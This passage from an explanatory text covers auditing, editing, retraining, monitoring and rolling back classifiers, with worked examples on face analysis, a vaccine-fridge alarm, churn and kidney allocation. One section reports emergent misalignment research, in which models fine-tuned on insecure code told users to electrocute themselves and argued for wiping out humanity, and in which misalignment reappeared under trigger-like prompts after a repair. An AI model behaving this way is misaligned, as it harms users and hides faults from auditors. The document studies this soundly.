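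Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin type, and submitted them to each program. All three programs misclassified less than 1% of the men with lighter skin. The table gives the error rates for women with darker skin and the results of a second audit, published by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini in 2019.

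| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies had released new versions after the first audit. The second audit also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out. For the same group, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. This suggests public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve their programs. But the second audit used the same photographs as the first, so the companies may have improved more on faces like these than on others.

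The auditors found a large difference between groups without seeing any of the weights. They could not determine from outputs alone what had caused it, and neither audit could show what else had changed in the new versions.

### Which systems the European law covers

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems with certain high-risk uses, such as deciding whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential public benefits. Developers must document these systems, use suitable training data and allow for human oversight. People affected by a decision based on a system's output can ask for an explanation of the part it played.

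These duties apply only if the system counts as AI. Under the Act's definition, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules written solely by people. EU law didn't apply to Robodebt, which was an Australian scheme. But if a European government introduced the same arithmetic, the system would probably fall outside the definition, because people decided to divide the annual income by 26. A learned model that identified supposed overpayments would fall inside it. The government could then avoid the Act's duties by using the cruder method.

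The Rotterdam and Amsterdam models and the face-analysis programs all learned from data, so they would almost certainly count as AI. The aged-care tool follows fixed rules, but data helped to shape them, and it is hard to say whether people alone defined them. The sepsis score learned its weights from data, which suggests that it is AI. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in a passage on optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. A company could cite that passage to argue that a similar score is not AI, although a court could disagree.

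A written rule that the AI Act doesn't cover is still subject to other laws. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, whether the procedure was written or learned. Laws on welfare and public administration apply too. Robodebt was unlawful under the law on welfare payments.

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that what matters is whether affected people can see how a system works, whether professionals can use their judgement and whether anyone has to answer for the decisions, not whether the aged-care tool is AI. The Robodebt commission similarly recommended that people subject to automated decisions should have a way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, that the rules and algorithms should be public, and that a separate body should monitor and audit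 such decisions. These recommendations apply to both written rules and learned models. The Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with them when it introduced the aged-care tool.

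## Changing what a classifier does after an audit

When an audit finds a fault, someone has to change the classifier, and the change can also affect decisions that were already right.

### Moving one limit of the alarm

Suppose a clinic switches to a vaccine that stays usable up to 9 °C and wants to raise the alarm's hot limit from 8 to 9 °C. In the written rule, someone replaces the 8 with a 9. In network A, four parameters affect the hot limit, and changing any one of them can move it to 9 °C.

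| Change | New hot limit | New cold limit |
|---|---|---|
| -5.4 to -6.3 | 9 °C | -0.06 °C |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 9 °C | -0.06 °C |
| 1.1 to 0.733 | 9 °C | -0.06 °C |
| -1.98 to -2.97 | 9 °C | -1.09 °C |

The numbers in the top three rows affect only the unit that responds to heat. The output constant, -1.98, affects both limits, and after that edit the alarm stays silent at -1 °C, a temperature at which hepatitis B vaccine has already frozen. An engineer who has not decoded the network could easily choose this edit, because lowering the constant is an obvious way to make the alarm sound less often. Requiring z to be above 0.99 instead of 0, without changing the weights, has exactly the same effect.

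The engineer can catch the mistake by running the old and new versions on all 701 possible readings and listing those where the decision changed. Changing -5.4 affects ten readings, from 8.1 to 9.0 °C. Changing the output constant also affects another ten, from -1.0 to -0.1 °C. In network B, even changing -5.4 has the side effect of silencing the alarm above 40.3 °C instead of 40.8 °C. The list would include the five readings affected, which might lead the engineer to the fault that the held-out test missed.

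This comparison requires only black-box access to both versions. But with more inputs, the engineer can compare the versions only on a sample, which may not contain the cases that changed. Retraining on new examples gives the engineer even less control than editing a number, since a single training step on a warm reading moved both of network A's limits.

### Editing a large rule base

Edits to written rules can have side effects too, because one rule may use another's result. Suppose the clinic's software also calls an engineer when the alarm has sounded on three days in a week. A refrigerator with a failing compressor reaches 8.5 °C every afternoon. Under the old limit, this would set off the alarm each day and an engineer would come to repair it. Under the new, higher limit, the alarm stays silent and nobody comes. The dependent rule is easy to find when there are only two rules, but finding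 one was much harder in XCON, which had 6,200.

The people who maintained GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests in a clinical laboratory in the 1980s, kept the cases it had got wrong. After each edit, they could run the program on those cases again to see whether the change had broken anything.

Compton and Jansen drew on this experience when they proposed ripple-down rules in 1988. They had come to think an expert's rule is a justification for one case in its context, so it rarely holds in general. In their method, the expert attaches an exception to a faulty rule instead of editing the rule. The exception's conditions must hold for the misclassified case and for none of the earlier cases the rule got right.

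Suppose the alarm sounds at 8.4 °C while a nurse is restocking the refrigerator, and the vaccine is fine. The expert adds an exception to the rule "alarm above 8 °C" so that the alarm stays silent when the door is open. The exception applies only to cases that reach this rule, so it cannot change any decision at 8 °C or below. The method also guarantees that the alarm still gives the right answer on the stored cases the rule had handled correctly. But if the door was closed in all of those cases, the exception can also silence the alarm when someone leaves the door open all night and the temperature reaches 30 °C.

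### Retraining and churn

Developers usually change a learned classifier by retraining it, often on newer data. Churn is the share of cases on which the old and new versions give different answers. With two classes, every changed answer is either a win, where the new version corrects an error, or a loss, where it makes a new one. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, then

change in accuracy = w - l

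churn = w + l

Many decisions can change even when a classifier's accuracy barely does. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the new version keeps every right answer and corrects errors on 1% of cases, 1% of decisions change. If it corrects all of the old errors but makes new ones on 9% of cases, 19% of decisions change.

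High churn also makes it harder to tell whether the new version is better. Developers can run both versions on a large set of unlabelled cases and pay people to label only those where the answers differ. In the example with 1% churn, every difference is a win, so about ten labels are enough to show a significant improvement. With 19% churn, only 10 in 19 differences are wins, so the developers need almost 1,000 labels.

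To reduce churn, Cormier and colleagues trained the new version partly to imitate the old one. Where the old version was right, the training target was halfway between the correct label and the old version's score. Where it was wrong, the target was the correct label at half strength. They tried this on three datasets with three training methods each. Churn fell in all nine cases, by 14% to 46%, and the new version's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. However, *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) warns that a new model that follows the old one too closely learns less from new data, and that some changed predictions are corrections the owner wants.

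Churn can be high even when nobody intends to change anything. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of small networks to classify chemical compounds in nine datasets, giving each network in a pair a different random resample of the same training set. On average, the two networks' accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test compounds. Most of the training sets were small, but the largest, with 4,658 examples, still had 15.2% churn.

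Averaging several networks trained on different resamples cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Averaging networks trained on the same resample did not reliably help. An owner who can train and run several networks can make decisions more stable, but an explanation that an auditor accepted for one person's result may still not apply after the next update.

### Keeping an audited property through an update

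An owner might accept some churn as long as the property the auditor checked stays the same. Ajarra and Basu (2026) study this in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* for statistical parity, which compares how often two groups get a positive decision. If a lender approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 8 percentage points.

In 2022, Yan and Zhang proposed requiring the owner to keep the model's answers the same on a chosen set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that enough cases to protect the property would determine almost the whole model, so the owner could hardly update it. In their scheme, the owner tells the auditor which class of models the next version will come from, such as random forests. The auditor samples the current model's decisions and looks for models in that class with the same gap, within a tolerance ε. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit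 finds all of them.

The difficulty depends on the SP dimension, Ajarra and Basu's measure of how many different ways the class can treat the two groups. They prove that a weak audit is possible if and only if this number is finite. The number of decisions the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by the square of the tolerance, ε, so halving ε takes about four times as many decisions. The theory covers networks of fixed size but not those with unlimited parameters.

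They tested the method on the COMPAS records and on a dataset of student results, replacing a logistic regression with a small network or a random forest. The text reports errors below the tolerance of 0.5 points, but the results table gives 2.3 points for the COMPAS records and 0.8 for the students, with 1,000 labelled decisions. This is too little evidence to rely on the method in a real audit.

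Preserving the gap also gives limited protection, because individual decisions can change while the gap stays the same. Suppose a fraud model flags 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the updated model flags 30 others in each group. The gap is zero both times, but 120 of the 200 decisions have changed. If the original gap was unfair, an update that preserves it is just as unfair. The gap can also change without any update to the model, because it depends on who applies.

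### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers also update language models by fine-tuning them. These models are not classifiers, but experiments on them show how far the effects of a change can spread. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

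The examples' apparent purpose seems to matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in Betley's study the misalignment did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code, then fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones.

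The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r' the rate after, their measure is

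(r' - r)/(1 - r)

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, scores 0.4. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the prompts alone did not cause the change. But Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, which may explain part of its score, and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

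Researchers disagree about how to measure the effect. Most use another language model to judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers in different ways, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. The result also depends on the questions. In Domingues's experiments, models trained on insecure code scored zero on eight of Betley's questions, but their rate of discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the scale above.

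Researchers also disagree about the cause. Training may strengthen a malicious persona that the model already contains, or the model may pick up the intent that the examples imply. Other researchers attribute the misalignment to the training process itself. The result with educational code favours the intent explanation. But when Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd data, 5.88% of its answers were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet-related themes. Some of the misalignment in other studies may therefore come from unusual training data in general.

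Developers can try to repair the damage with more training, but an ordinary retest may not show whether it worked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When the instructions resembled those of the original coding task, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. An auditor checking a repair should therefore include cases that resemble the data that caused the problem.

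### A written limit around the network

An owner who doesn't know how a network works can still control some of its decisions by adding a written rule that overrides it. For the refrigerator, the rule could sound the alarm above 8 °C and at -0.5 °C or below, whatever the network's output. The alarm would then sound at 45 °C, where network B alone is silent. An auditor can confirm this by reading the rule's two comparisons, and it stays true however often someone retrains the network. It holds only if the thermometer works and the program applies the rule last.

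Under the rule, the network decides only between the two limits, where all network A adds is an alarm slightly before the vaccine freezes. An owner who can write down the full requirement has little reason to use a network. Written limits are more useful when people can state only part of what they want. For example, a clinic could let the two diabetes guidelines decide the clear cases and use the network for everyone else. The network could then no longer miss women whom the guidelines correctly identify, but the clinic would keep the guidelines' mistakes.

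A limit can also be wrong for a particular case. If nobody may depart from it, as with Australia's aged-care tool, it prevents people from correcting errors as well as making them.

### Referring uncertain cases to people

A classifier can also refer its least certain cases to a person. One way to find them is to train several equally accurate models and see where they disagree. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) bases referral on how clearly the models' combined score favours one class and how much each model's score varies when the input changes slightly.

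A referral system can err by sending a person a case that the models had right, which wastes the person's time, or by letting a wrong answer through. In experiments with fine-tuned language models, Banerjee and colleagues found that using several models instead of one let through far fewer wrong answers and only moderately increased referrals. They also prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the models behave, that if predictions for a case would be consistent across a very large group of models, they will probably be consistent across a small group too.

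Banerjee and colleagues point out that agreement between models doesn't guarantee a right answer. Networks A and B disagree at 45 °C, so someone who ran both would refer that reading. But two copies of network B would both classify the vaccine as fine. Similarly, any accurate model trained on the old pneumonia records would probably learn that asthma lowers the risk of death, so disagreement between models would not identify the asthmatic patients. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the reviewer is always right, but a tired doctor with hundreds of referrals may not be.

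Referral can also help with churn. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained a model once more and ranked the compounds by how much its predictions had changed. Reviewing the top 30% covered 58% to 100% of the decisions that would flip between versions, depending on the dataset. An owner can use this ranking to identify unstable decisions, though a stable decision may still be wrong.

### Reviewing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

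If a model consists of readable rules, people can review each rule once rather than every uncertain case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies this to donated kidneys in the United States, where almost 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and the kidney deteriorates until someone accepts it. Organisations can place a kidney faster by skipping patients in the order, but this is unfair to those patients.

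The models estimate p, the probability that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the order has an expected loss of 1 - p, because the kidney may go to waste. Leaving the order has an expected loss of βp, where β is the loss from skipping patients unnecessarily. Keeping to the order is therefore better when p is at least 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds.

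The system uses two sets of learned rules, one from a decision tree and one from a random forest. Each rule has a 99% Wilson interval for p, calculated from kidneys not used to train the models. A rule recommends an action only if its whole interval is on one side of two-thirds. One rule covers kidneys with a poor quality score, scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval runs from 3% to 7%, so it recommends leaving the order. Another has an interval from 49% to 71%, so it makes no recommendation. If the two models recommend opposite actions, or neither recommends one, the system defers the kidney.

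The rules decided 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5%, which went to XGBoost instead of to people. The combined system predicted early acceptance correctly for 80.2% of kidneys, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone. But when only one of the two models made a recommendation, which happened for 14.2% of kidneys, the rules were right 57% to 61% of the time. An owner who wanted people to handle the difficult cases would probably need to refer these kidneys as well.

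In the study, 113 rules contributed to decisions. Pollack and colleagues propose that clinicians review these rules before anyone automates a decision, but here an AI agent based on GPT-6 reviewed them. It chose 20 documents, mostly research papers, and compared each rule with them. It marked 62 rules "decide", meaning the system could provisionally use them, 43 "defer", meaning a doctor should look at them, and the other eight "deviate", meaning the opposite action might be better.

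One of those eight rules recommends departing from the order for some kidneys with a good quality score but a high level of creatinine, a sign of injury. Doctors had often turned such kidneys down, but recent studies suggest that they can work well after a transplant. The rule described past decisions correctly, so it would have passed a held-out test. The agent could question the rule because it was readable and could be compared with outside evidence.

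Reviewing the rules is far less work than reviewing every kidney, and each decision about a rule applies to every kidney the rule covers. But nobody has yet shown that the agent's verdicts match those of clinicians. The agent also chose its own reading and developed its own criteria. Retraining could change the rules, and someone would then have to review them again.

### Monitoring, rollback and switching off

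A monitor compares the cases a classifier receives in use with those in its test. In the refrigerator test, 12 of 200 readings came from frozen batches. If a new group of clinics had the same mix of cases, the number of readings from frozen batches in another 200 would average 12, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 3.4. A monitor that raises a warning at more than 22 would rarely raise a false alarm, but would almost always detect a region where 30% of batches freeze. A simpler monitor could flag any reading above 30 °C, because network B's training data contained none.

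Monitors like these need no labels, but they miss changes that don't affect the inputs. If the clinic switches to a vaccine that spoils at 6 °C, the temperatures look the same as before and the alarm is wrong more often. To detect this, someone has to keep checking batches for spoilage, including some for which the alarm did not sound. The owner still has to act on any problem that monitoring reveals.

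Rollback means restoring an earlier version. If the owner has kept the old weights, threshold and software, the classifier will again give the same answers to the same inputs, and nobody needs to understand either version. This is more reliable than trying to undo a change with further training, which left some of the bad behaviour in place in *Conditional misalignment*. However, rollback also brings back the old version's faults, and that version may no longer suit current cases. Nor does rollback undo actions people have already taken on the classifier's decisions, such as collecting debts or throwing away vaccine.

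Switching a classifier off only stops it from making more decisions, and someone must have the authority and the will to do it. Critics had explained what was wrong with Robodebt years before the government stopped using it. What happens next depends on what replaces the classifier. If the clinic switches off its refrigerator alarm, staff will hear nothing even when the temperature is unsafe, so the clinic needs a replacement ready, such as the written rule or a nurse who reads the thermometer.
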